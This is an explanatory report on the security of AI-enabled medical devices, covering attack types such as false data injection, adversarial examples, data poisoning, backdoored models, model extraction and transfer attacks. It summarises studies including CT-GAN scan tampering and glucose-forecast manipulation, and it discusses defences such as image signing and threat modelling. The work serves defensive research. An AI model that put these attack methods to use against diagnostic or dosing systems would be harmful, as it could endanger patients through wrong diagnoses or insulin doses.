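# Security of AI-enabled medical devices: research incentives and defensive design

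## What AI-enabled medical devices are and how they can be attacked

An AI-enabled medical device is a regulated medical product, either hardware or standalone software, that relies on a machine-learned model to function. The model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to example data, such as thousands of mammograms, each with a radiologist's verdict, and it makes predictions for new patients. Doctors use these devices to look for tumours in scans or irregular heartbeats in recordings, and some patients use them at home to calculate insulin doses. Attackers can exploit flaws in these devices, as they can in other networked software. The devices' reliance on data, in both training and use, also exposes them to some attacks that older devices don't face.

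An AI-enabled medical device can be software alone, known in the trade as "software as a medical device", or software built into hardware. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. d-Nav is an app that runs on an ordinary phone and predicts insulin doses for people with diabetes. GI Genius is a physical module with software that analyses the video from an endoscope and points out possible lesions in the gut. The difference matters for security because it affects how much of the equipment the manufacturer controls. The maker of d-Nav does not choose the patient's phone or the other apps on it. The maker of GI Genius designs the module, but the video still comes from endoscope cameras, which the paper lists as a possible way in for an attacker. Standalone software is now the more common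 form. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 86 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between April and June 2026, and 63 of them were software alone.

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, which had 1,614 entries in September 2026. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,230 of them in radiology, about 76 percent. Cardiovascular devices were second, with 154. The list has grown quickly, with 335 entries from 2025 compared with 18 from 2016. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because the FDA finds entries by searching its own documents for AI-related terms and can miss a device whose public summary lacks them.

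The number of devices in a specialty is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Mitra and colleagues found relatively more reports of adverse events (injuries and malfunctions) for devices in clinical chemistry, which includes glucose management, and in cardiology and neurology than for radiology devices, which are far more numerous.

### One reading, from patient to treatment

An AI-enabled medical device such as d-Nav depends on many parts. The patient measures their glucose with a meter or wears a continuous monitor. They type the reading into the app, or a cloud service linked to the meter sends it. Some parts of the program run on the phone, and others may run in the cloud. The model predicts a dose, the app displays it, and the patient injects the insulin. A physician has a separate interface to the same system.

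An attacker can act at nearly all of these steps. The meter, the phone and the cloud server are all peripherals, meaning equipment that feeds data to the device or carries its output. Someone who controls the meter or its connection can change the reading before it reaches the model. Mitra and colleagues list flaws in Android as a possible entry point for d-Nav. Such flaws could let malicious software on the phone change the reading too, or alter a correctly computed dose before it appears on the screen. A compromised configuration file can change the model's parameters. Someone could also have tampered with the manufacturer's training data long before the patient installed the app.

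In a hospital, the data passes through more shared equipment. A scanner sends its image to the PACS, the hospital system that stores medical images and passes them to viewers and analysis software, including the model. The model marks suspicious areas and a radiologist decides what to do. For MammoScreen, a breast cancer detector, Mitra and colleagues name the PACS server as the entry point and cite a known flaw in it. The radiologist may notice that the model's answer does not fit the image, but this safeguard helps much less if the attacker has replaced the stored image, because the radiologist then reads the same false image as the model. People who use glucose or heart monitors at home often have no clinician watching.

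Securing the AI-enabled device is therefore not enough, as Mitra and colleagues argue. An attacker can enter through another machine on the hospital network and send false data to the device without breaking into it. For this reason, the design tool in *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) treats every component of the system as a possible place to inject false data.

### Kinds of attack

An ordinary software attack exploits a weakness unrelated to machine learning, such as a coding error or a stolen password. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data until they pay, hit the cloud services of the radiotherapy company Elekta and affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and notes that AI is mostly software and so has all of software's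 usual weaknesses. The study was done for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

False data injection means sending fabricated or altered readings to a model while it is in use. If an attacker changes a glucose reading from 80 to 280 on its way to a dosing app, the model may compute a dose suited to high blood sugar, and the patient would then inject far too much insulin. A better model would not have prevented this, because the model worked correctly on the reading it received.

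An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the attacker looks for a change *δ*, smaller than some limit *ε*, such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*). In an image, *δ* is a small adjustment to the brightness of many pixels. Each adjustment moves the model's score a little, and the attacker can choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel so that the effects add up. The model could then classify a mammogram with a visible tumour as normal, even though the image looks unchanged to a radiologist. If the attacker delivers an adversarial example through a hacked camera or server, the attack is also false data injection. The two problems still need different defences. Checking that a reading came from the patient's meter addresses the false glucose value, while the altered mammogram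 requires robustness, which is how far a model keeps giving correct answers when someone manipulates its inputs.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, an attacker could relabel photographs of malignant moles as benign, so that a skin cancer detector learns to miss them. A single successful attack affects every hospital that installs the model.

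A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A chest X-ray model with a backdoor might perform well on every ordinary test but report clear lungs whenever a small mark appears in one corner of the image. Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and they must then also be able to put the trigger into images that the device receives later. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoors can also enter through the source code, particularly when a company outsources the training.

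Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, means recovering information about a model that its owner wants to keep secret. A rival could send many heart recordings to a cloud-based arrhythmia detector and train a copy on its outputs. The owner loses money, and the copy also creates a safety problem because adversarial examples that work on one model often work on another. An attacker can therefore prepare them on the copy without the manufacturer noticing.

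Large language models add another type of attack, prompt injection, in which malicious text in the input redirects the model. Chase and colleagues found that manufacturers had not widely adopted these models inside devices, so prompt injection plays a small part here.

### Who the attacker is and what they know

Whether any of these attacks threatens a particular device depends on the attacker. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they know, what they can do and what they want. A ransomware gang wants to stop a service until somebody pays, and it doesn't need to know anything about the model. A clinic that defrauds an insurer wants one specific wrong answer and, unlike most attackers, doesn't need to break into anything because it produces the scans itself. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) raises insurance fraud as a motive, since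 a claim might pass because a model has scored a manipulated case wrongly.

Manufacturers can also leave a class of attacker out of their threat models. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) finds gaps in existing guidance on threat models for cases where someone uses technology to abuse a person who depends on a device, by watching the device's data or manipulating it. For example, encryption between the meter and the phone would keep out a stranger but would not stop a partner who shares the home and knows the phone's passcode.

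Researchers vary the attacker's knowledge of the model more than any other part of the threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only its outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. The attacker might know the design but not the exact parameters, or have similar patient data to work with. Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial device, and according to NIST, the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection, however. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with fairly few queries, typically under 1,000. An online service open to anyone with an account might well allow that many, though a module in a locked endoscopy room probably would not.

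### Demonstrations, flaws and attacks on patients

There are three kinds of evidence for all this, and they support quite different conclusions. Laboratory demonstrations show that a model fails when a researcher manipulates it. Flaws in products show that equipment on sale contains something an attacker could use. Attacks on patients are actual events with victims.

Researchers have demonstrated many attacks in the laboratory. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker with partial knowledge could fool several kinds of medical model through changes too small for a clinician to notice. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, a 2024 legal study by Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, describes a 2015 poisoning experiment in which Mozaffari-Kermani and colleagues added malicious records to health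 datasets. The accuracy of models trained on those datasets fell by as much as 24 percent. Biasin and colleagues think a real attack would likely do the same damage. That seems too confident, because the experimenters had direct access to the datasets, and a manufacturer that tests its model on clean data would probably notice so large a fall. A poisoning attack aimed at one rare condition would be harder to detect.

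Product flaws are also well documented, though mostly in the equipment and software around the model. Mitra and colleagues cite a survey of about 966 medical devices from 117 vendors, with and without AI, that found 993 vulnerabilities. Working methods of attack were already public for 160 of them. Most of the vulnerabilities (741) were in health IT applications.

The same team examined 15 AI-enabled devices by hand and judged 11 of them vulnerable to false data injection, with possible consequences ranging from loss of sight to death. One was IDx-DR, which detects eye disease in people with diabetes. It takes its images from a retinal camera that comes with a PC running Windows 7, an operating system with known flaws.

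The researchers arrived at the figure of 11 in 15 by matching known weaknesses in compatible peripherals with published attacks on the type of model each device used. They had to guess the type for several products, and they did not report breaking into the 11 devices. This kind of desk analysis can also overcount. When Hallajiyan and colleagues automated it and tried it on five FDA-cleared devices, only about 63 percent of the vulnerabilities their tool retrieved were correct matches. The 11-in-15 figure is still worrying because it suggests that the conditions for an attack are often present, but it does not measure how often an attack would work.

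Attacks have disrupted patient care, as when ransomware made a service unavailable in the Elekta case, but no one has publicly confirmed a case in which an attacker harmed a patient by manipulating a device's model. Biasin and colleagues come closest to addressing this directly. They wrote in 2024 that they knew of no successful poisoning attack, but their statement covers only poisoning.

Outside medicine, people fool models for gain. NIST describes more than 80,000 attempts to deceive the face recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020, many with masks or pictures of other people, to claim unemployment benefits. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these examples by cropping, masking or blurring images, without mathematical optimisation.

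It is debatable how reassuring the lack of a medical case is. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of adverse event reports on AI-enabled devices that found missing or wrong sensor data in more than 80 percent of events. A reading falsified by an attacker would look much like these errors, and hospitals have little reason to suspect a crime when a sensor gives a strange value. Chase and colleagues add that engineers often cannot reconstruct why a model gave a particular answer. However, faulty sensors are common and explain such reports well enough without an attacker, and criminals who want money can use ransomware without learning anything about the model. On present evidence, ordinary software flaws and false data seem a more immediate danger than finely tuned changes to pixels.

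The remaining questions are which design choices make these devices harder to attack or limit the harm from an attack, and who has a reason to research those choices.

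## Sensors, networks and where the model runs

A manufacturer determines much of a device's exposure to attack before anyone trains the model. Its engineers choose which meters, cameras and scanners the device accepts, how they connect, which operating systems the software supports, and whether the model runs on a phone, on a hospital computer or in the cloud. Each choice adds or removes a way for false data to reach the model.

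### How design choices open routes

Medical device manufacturers often control less of the finished system than other makers of connected equipment do. Hallajiyan and colleagues note that with cars and industrial controllers, one company usually designs both the device and its cloud software. By contrast, patients and hospitals assemble many medical systems themselves from several vendors' parts, and most of these users have no training in security. Dreamed Advisor Pro, an app that recommends insulin doses, accepts nine models of continuous glucose monitor and every ordinary glucose meter with regulatory approval (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, 2024). Its maker can therefore hardly predict which flaws a particular patient's equipment will contain.

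A company that sells its software together with hardware can choose the operating system, but this helps only if someone keeps that system up to date. Elnawawy and colleagues report that the vendor decided not to patch one flaw in the Windows 7 computer supplied with IDx-DR's camera because it assumed that most users would move to Windows 10.

The type of connection affects how close an attacker must come. To exploit a Bluetooth flaw, an attacker must be within radio range, so is probably an insider, a neighbour or a member of the household. An attacker can reach a flawed network camera over the internet from anywhere. Some glucose systems transfer readings through a USB cable, which removes the radio route, but the patient has to plug in the meter each time.

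Moving the model between phone and cloud changes the routes open to an attacker without necessarily reducing their number. The insulin-dosing app d-Nav can run its model in either place, and Mitra and colleagues' diagram of it shows an internet link in both cases. If the model runs in the cloud, the dose must cross the internet to reach the phone, and if it runs on the phone, the glucose readings must cross the internet from the meter's cloud service. One intrusion into a cloud server could affect every patient who depends on it, while a model stored on a phone is easier for a rival or an attacker to copy.

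A typical US hospital has more than 3,850 connected medical devices, according to a figure cited in *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (Deb, Lupu and colleagues, 2025). Dividing the hospital's network into segments with few links between them should make it harder for an intruder to get from an office computer to the PACS. Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the vendor MediTechSafe, simulated this in *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*. Exposure was 56 percent higher in their connected network than in their segmented one. However, they had made links between segments about four times as likely in the connected network, which almost guaranteed higher exposure there, and they do not offer the figure as an estimate for real hospitals.

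### What a false reading does to a dose

A simplified dosing rule shows how much harm one false reading can do. Suppose that a system computes a correction dose by subtracting the target glucose from the reading and dividing by the patient's insulin sensitivity, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers their glucose:

dose = (reading − target) / sensitivity

A patient's true glucose is 100 mg/dL, the target is 110 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. The true reading gives (100 − 110) / 50 = −0.2, so the patient needs no insulin. If an attacker changes the reading to 250 mg/dL, the system computes a dose of (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units.

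By the same rule, 2.8 units would lower the patient's glucose by 140 mg/dL, which is more than the 100 they started with. In a real body, glucose doesn't keep falling in proportion to the dose, and the patient might notice symptoms and eat something. But 0.6 units would be enough to bring this patient to 70, around the level at which low blood sugar begins. A real system also allows for meals and for insulin still active in the body, and its model may forecast glucose instead of using the latest reading directly, but it still relies on the readings. A dose limit or a check for implausible jumps could catch this attack, although an attacker could instead raise the readings gradually.

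### The attack on glucose forecasts

Elnawawy and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia and Canada's National Research Council, tested how well such an attack works against a learned model. In their scenario, the attacker wants the system to treat a patient with normal or low glucose as if their glucose were high. The attacker can alter readings from the continuous glucose monitor as they travel over Bluetooth, and can read but not change other data on the phone, such as meals and past insulin doses. The researchers describe the attack as black-box.

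The model inside Dreamed Advisor Pro is confidential, so the team used a published one that forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes, recorded about every five minutes for eight weeks. The team used a separate model for each person and one for all six together. An automated tool searched for false readings that would push the forecast into the high range, which the team defined as above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and above 180 mg/dL after a meal. To keep the false readings physically possible, the team limited them to values between the relevant threshold and 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the dataset.

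The success rate varied a great deal from patient to patient:

| True glucose level | Fasting, lowest and highest patient | After a meal, lowest and highest patient |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% and 100% | 44.2% and 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% and 100% | 28.0% and 100% |

Attacks on fasting patients worked more often because the readings needed a smaller change to cross the lower threshold. Some patients were harder to attack, and the researchers guessed that this was because their richer histories had produced a more robust model.

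The team measured these rates on recorded data and relied on earlier research for the claim that an attacker could break into the Bluetooth link. They counted an attack as a success if the forecast crossed the threshold, regardless of the resulting insulin dose. With the numbers from the worked example, a forecast of 126 would lead to about 0.3 units of insulin and a forecast of 181 to about 1.4. Even the smaller dose is dangerous for someone whose glucose is already low, but the table does not give the share of attacks that would have seriously hurt a patient.

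The false readings were also above the threshold, and a good forecasting model should follow a rise in glucose. A simple formula would have done no better, as the worked example shows. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unprotected readings than about a weakness specific to machine learning.

Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system when they wrote, but manufacturers have had to act on related flaws in insulin pumps. Mitra and colleagues found one recall that affected more than 90,000 users over a possible security flaw in the pumps' remote controllers. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps because a person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change the insulin delivery. Both recalls concerned the pump and its radio link, and neither involved a learned model.

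### How 11 devices out of 15 came to be judged vulnerable

The same group wanted to know whether the problem extended beyond diabetes. Elnawawy and colleagues reviewed 20 authorised devices from 13 medical specialties. Mitra and colleagues later published a list of 15 devices, many of them the same products, and judged 11 of the 15 vulnerable to false data injection.

To match published attacks with known flaws, the reviewers began with each manufacturer's public summary, which often contains little about security. If neither the summary nor the company's website gave the model type, they assumed the product worked like a published model for the same task. They next looked for at least one known flaw in the compatible peripherals and connections that would let someone read or alter the data. The 11 devices appear to be those for which they could cite a specific flaw or attack. For the other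 four, including the One Drop glucose system and the Air Next spirometer, the list gives only a general channel such as Bluetooth or the internet.

The differences between the two reviews show how much depends on judgement. In 2024 the group recorded WellDoc BlueStar, a diabetes app, as using a convolutional neural network. The later review listed it as using a gradient boosting machine, a quite different technique based on decision trees, and marked this as a best guess. The 2024 review found no known flaw in d-Nav's sensors, but the later one counted d-Nav among the 11 because it included flaws in Android. Including them is reasonable because the app runs on a phone, but almost any phone app would qualify by that standard.

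Some of the 11 affected devices share weaknesses. IDx-DR and another retinal system use the same camera computer, and two of the diabetes products have the same Android flaws. The reviewers didn't check whether a given clinic had installed the patches, or whether an attacker who exploited the flaw could reach the model. They also picked the devices by hand, and five of the 15 are for diabetes, so the sample doesn't show that about three-quarters of all AI-enabled medical devices are vulnerable. The other four devices in the review may be no safer, as nobody tested them either.

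The review supports a narrower conclusion that, for most of the devices it covered, a manufacturer that examined only its own software would have missed a published flaw in something the software depends on.

### Analysing the whole system

To find such flaws before a device goes on sale, the group uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), which is based on an approach engineers first developed to study accidents. The analyst starts with a harm to the patient and works back to the circumstances that could cause it, rather than starting with a component and looking for bugs, as in an ordinary security test.

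Mitra and colleagues applied the method to d-Nav. They first drew a control diagram with a box for each person, device and program, and arrows for the readings and commands that pass between them. The diagram includes the patient, the meter, the meter's cloud service, the model and the phone. They then listed the technology in each box. For this step, the analyst answers a questionnaire about the communication protocol and its version, whether the link is encrypted, which operating system and outside software the component needs, who enters or checks data by hand, and whether electromagnetic interference could affect the component.

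They used this list to search a public database of known vulnerabilities, and found possible ways in at a compatible meter, at the Wi-Fi and internet links on either side of the model, and in Android. Finally, they connected a flaw to a harm. In one scenario, an attacker exploits an unpatched flaw in the patient's home router and replaces a glucose reading on its way to the cloud. The model then recommends too much insulin. Giving that dose is the unsafe action, and the harm is dangerously low blood sugar. The analyst can turn the scenario into a requirement, for example that the model must never use a reading whose origin the system has not verified.

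The method can also reveal combinations of weaknesses that look harmless when each part is reviewed separately. Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can see a pump's commands but not change them. This would count as a minor privacy problem in a review of the pump alone, but it is more serious in the whole system because the attacker can use the information to invent glucose readings that fit the patient's recent doses.

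Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so Hallajiyan and colleagues built SAMD to automate the search for flaws and the writing of scenarios. The tool took about three minutes for IDx-DR, compared with their estimate of 5.5 hours for an analyst. The researchers confirmed 36 of the flaws it flagged across five devices, 14 of which had no patch yet. One was in an image viewer compatible with IDx-DR, and the researchers suggest that the manufacturer could authenticate the image data or restrict use of that viewer.

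Two other language models judged SAMD's scenarios to be 95.3 percent accurate on average. That average weights the five devices equally, but nearly half of the scenarios were for IDx-DR, where the tool did worst. Weighting each scenario equally gives about 89 percent. The judges checked only whether the steps were consistent with the documents, and nobody carried out the attacks.

The tool retrieves at most the ten most recent flaws for each technology, so it could miss old flaws in the old computers that hospitals keep running. It also searches a public database, so it can't find flaws that nobody has reported. A manufacturer would get more from the tool than an outsider would, because the manufacturer has the full component list and public documents often omit parts of it.

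### Tampered scans

Images raise the same problem, but a trained specialist often looks at them too. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested how much protection this gives against tampering with three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs. Their software uses a generative adversarial network, which trains one neural network to produce fake tissue and a second to distinguish it from real tissue, with each improving in response to the other. They trained one version to add tumours and another to remove them. Both replace only a small block of the scan and use the surrounding anatomy to make the new tissue fit.

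The team first tested whether an attacker could access the scans. With a hospital's permission, they took 30 seconds to hide a small computer on the cable between a CT scanner and the PACS, then scanned a medical dummy. The images crossed the network in two transmissions, both readable, although one nominally used an encrypted protocol. The PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals did not turn on encryption because it was "not common practice".

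Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 80 complete scans without knowing about the tampering. Thirty scans had fake tumours added, 30 had real tumours erased, ten showed real cancer and ten were healthy. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the patients with fake tumours and called 94 percent of the patients with erased tumours healthy. In a second trial of 20 scans, they had been told about the attack but still misdiagnosed 60 percent of the patients with fake tumours and 87 percent of those with erased ones.

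These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its evaluation section gives higher averages of 99.2 and 95.8 percent for the first trial and 70 and 90 percent for the second. They seem to be higher because they also include the screening software, which the attack fooled every time. That software had won a 2017 lung cancer detection competition and was not an authorised device.

The quality of the fakes mattered. When the researchers pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The study was small, with only five scans of each kind in the second trial, and half of the scans in the first trial appeared to show cancer, far more than in normal screening. The radiologists also did not have earlier scans or other test results that might have made them suspicious. The results are strong evidence that a good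 fake can pass a careful reading of the image, but weaker evidence of how often it would lead to the wrong treatment.

No one seems to have repeated the trial with new radiologists and the same kind of CT tampering. The closest later experiment is *Jekyll* (2021), which added signs of an enlarged heart to chest X-rays. Medical professionals judged 150 images each, 50 of them fake, and their verdicts on the real and fake disease images did not differ statistically.

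*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a larger study, published in *Radiology* in March 2026. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at X-rays, half of which were made entirely by AI. Only 41 percent of the radiologists noticed AI-generated images before learning the study's purpose. Once they knew it, the radiologists told real X-rays from fake ones with 75 percent accuracy on average, and more experienced readers did no better. Inventing a whole X-ray is a different task from altering a real patient's CT scan, so the study supports the general finding but doesn't confirm Mirsky's rates.

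Tampering has also become easier. Mirsky and colleagues had to assemble training data and train their own networks, but *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that general image editors can now add or remove lesions in real scans from a written instruction.

Software often detects traces of tampering better than people do. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025), a radiologist scored 72 percent on a mix of real and synthetic scans, while the detector scored 90 percent. But detectors learn the traces of particular generators. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) describe poor performance on unfamiliar generators as a main weakness of existing detectors. Their own detector, trained on images from one generator and tested on others, beat the alternatives by about nine points on a standard accuracy measure. This is an improvement, but a hospital can't know which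 generator an attacker will use, so a check that doesn't depend on how the fake looks would be better.

### Encryption, authentication and signatures

Cryptography provides such a check by showing where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and modern protocols also detect any change made in transit. Authentication lets each end of a connection confirm the other's identity, so that an attacker cannot use a laptop to impersonate the patient's glucose meter. Encryption and authentication, if used together and set up correctly, would stop the attack on the hospital cable and the assumed attack on the Bluetooth link.

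They protect the data only while it travels. The PACS has to decrypt an image to process it, and an intruder with control of the server could then change it. A digital signature stays with the image and can reveal such a change. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the image and signs it with a secret key. Any viewer or model can later recompute the fingerprint and check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed.

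| What the attacker does | Encrypted and authenticated link | Signature made at the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data on the network | Stops it | No effect |
| Alters data on the network | Stops it | Reveals it |
| Poses as the patient's sensor | Stops it | Reveals it |
| Alters an image stored in the PACS | No effect | Reveals it, if the viewer and the model check |
| Controls the scanner's computer before it signs | No effect | No effect |
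| Deceives the sensor itself | No effect | No effect |

Mirsky and colleagues think the best way to detect tampered scans is to have the scanner digitally sign them. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already has a place for signatures, and some PACS suppliers offer the feature, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use it. The *Radiology* study also recommends signing images when the technologist takes them.

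Uptake has been slow partly because of old equipment. Mirsky and colleagues found that many hospitals own scanners and databases that do not support encryption. Hospitals that adopt signing must also decide how to handle unsigned images. If the viewer accepts them, an attacker can delete the signature from a tampered scan, but if it rejects them, doctors lose access to years of older scans and to images from clinics that have not upgraded. The viewer could accept unsigned images with a warning, but staff who see the warning often will soon ignore it. Hospitals also need to manage keys and to sign images again after legitimate changes, such as compression. The signature must also cover the patient's identity and the time, or an attacker could substitute a genuine scan of someone else.

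Authentication between machines burdens users less than authentication of people. Deb and colleagues point out that a password on a ventilator could waste vital seconds in an emergency, that gloves and masks defeat fingerprint and face recognition, and that patients with arthritis or poor sight struggle with long passwords. A meter and a phone that exchange keys once, during setup, avoid most of these problems.

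A signature proves which sensor produced the data and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the data describes the patient. Elnawawy and colleagues cite a study in which radio emissions from mobile phones made home glucose meters less accurate, and an attack that uses invisible infrared light to mislead cameras. A meter under such interference would correctly sign its false reading, which would then pass every later check. So would a scan from a dishonest clinic that deliberately scanned the wrong person. To guard against sensor interference, the manufacturer needs physical shielding or a second, independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test to compare with the continuous monitor. Both cost money, and the second causes the patient some discomfort.

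### Interoperability

A manufacturer could avoid many of these routes by accepting only its own sensors, but patients would lose the benefits of interoperable equipment, meaning products from different companies that work together. Interoperability lets a person with diabetes choose the pump that suits them, keep a monitor they already own and replace one part without buying a new system. Connected devices also let a clinic follow a patient at home and let an insulin pump respond to glucose readings automatically.

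Patients have pushed for open systems, and the FDA has created categories for pumps, glucose monitors and dosing software that can securely exchange data and commands with other products. Mitra and colleagues list seven authorised insulin delivery systems that support interoperability, five of which have components in these categories. One of the seven, Twiist, uses dosing software from Tidepool that supports several makers' pumps and monitors. As of 2025, none of the seven used machine learning, though the researchers expected that to change. They describe the demand for such systems but do not measure whether interoperability improves patients' health, so its benefits can't be compared quantitatively with its risks.

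The added risk depends on how a manufacturer opens its system to other products. If an app works with nine monitors, 20 phones and four pumps, there are 720 possible combinations but only 33 products to examine. Reviewing them all is a lot of work but feasible if each connects through a fixed interface with authentication. A system that accepts every approved meter on the market is much harder to defend, because the manufacturer has no list to examine and no simple way to learn that one of the meters has a new flaw. Deb and colleagues add that many medical networks mix clinical devices with consumer products such as smartwatches, which have not gone through the same safety tests.

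A closed system is not automatically safer, either. Its single monitor may have a flaw that affects every user at once, and they would have no approved alternative. People also work around restrictions. Deb and colleagues heard from caregivers who used unofficial phone apps to give insulin remotely, and the manufacturer can neither test nor repair such apps. For most patients, a published list of supported peripherals, with authenticated connections and a way to remove products found to have serious flaws, seems better than a fully closed or fully open system. However, the manufacturer would have to keep checking other companies' products for as long as patients use the device.

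## The choice of model and training data

A manufacturer that has secured its sensors and connections still has to choose a model and training data. Developers of medical imaging software commonly start with a network that others have trained on public images, and some also use publicly available medical datasets. Others buy a general-purpose model and adjust it. These shortcuts save money and often improve accuracy, but they give attackers similar models to test attacks on and let outsiders influence what the device learns.

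### Attacks that transfer from one model to another

In a transfer attack, an attacker who can't see inside a product trains or downloads a substitute model that does the same job. They use their full knowledge of the substitute to find a small change to an image that makes the substitute misread it, then submit the altered image to the real product. They don't need to send the product any test queries first, so its maker has no suspicious traffic to notice.

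Transfer works because separately trained models often have similar boundaries between healthy and diseased images. A change that pushes an image across one model's boundary will probably push it across another's. The boundaries should be more alike if the models share a starting point, an architecture or training images.

*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the choice of model and the choice of training data each affect attacks. The researchers trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and spreading breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. Some models were first trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, while others started from random numbers. The attacks could change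 each pixel by at most 1 percent of the brightness range, which the researchers judged by eye to be subtle. The same changes had almost no effect when shuffled across the image, so the damage came from their pattern.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A score near 0 means the model ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order.

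| Product's model and attacker's substitute | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Model with random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
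| Both random, different architectures and patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Shared pretraining made the eye and chest models much easier to attack, even when the architectures differed. Pretraining had not made the lymph node models more accurate, however, and the pretrained ones were harder to attack than the others. The researchers suggest that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet when that knowledge is useful for the task, so two pretrained networks stay more alike on such tasks.

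Keeping the training data private also weakened the attack. When the substitute had the same architecture as the target but was trained on different patients from the same collection, the attacked lymph node model scored 0.67, compared with 0.41 when both were trained on the same data. Bortsova and colleagues point out that all earlier medical studies of this kind had trained the substitute on exactly the same data as the target. Those studies probably overstated the danger to products trained on private data.

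A manufacturer could avoid pretraining, but this can greatly reduce accuracy. With a tenth of the data, about 3,900 retinal photographs, the pretrained eye model scored 0.88 without an attack and 0.13 under one. The model trained from a random start barely changed under attack, from 0.61 to 0.60, but 0.61 is too low for clinical use. A small company with few images may therefore have no practical alternative to pretraining. Bortsova and colleagues recommend replacing standard components only in addition to other defences, and only where accuracy does not fall much.

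### Convolutional networks and transformers

The models in that study were convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image to pick out edges and textures. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and learns how each patch relates to all the others. In 2022 there was some evidence that switching to transformers would make pathology software safer.

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a convolutional network with a transformer at distinguishing three kinds of kidney cancer. Both were trained on tissue images from 897 patients and tested on 249 patients from another collection, and both scored about 0.96 on unaltered images. White-box attacks at three increasing strengths, all well below what a person could see, lowered the convolutional network's score to 0.919, 0.749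 and 0.429, and the transformer's to 0.944, 0.908 and 0.827. A black-box attack that relied on repeated queries, at the strongest of three levels, fooled the convolutional network on 24 percent of image tiles and the transformer on 3 percent.

At these three strengths, most of the attacks succeeded three to ten times as often on the convolutional network as on the transformer. The team recommended transformers for commercial products and described them as orders of magnitude more robust, which is a larger difference than its results show. One attack, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise, fooled the transformer on 45 to 62 percent of tiles. None of the six attacks used a substitute model, so the study does not show whether transformers resist attacks transferred from one.

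A 2026 experiment suggests that an attack designed on one model can also work on others. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. The team used the transformer UNI2-h to design a single noise pattern that an attacker could add to any tissue image. They then added it to images that had not been used to design the pattern or train the classifiers. Accuracy at recognising nine types of tissue fell from 97 to 12 percent with UNI2-h. It also fell from 97 to 26 percent with Virchow2 and from 96 to 49 percent with Prov-GigaPath, although the team had used neither model to design the pattern. On a different set of images, the pattern reduced the accuracy of two convolutional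 networks from 93 to 47 percent and from 83 to 20 percent.

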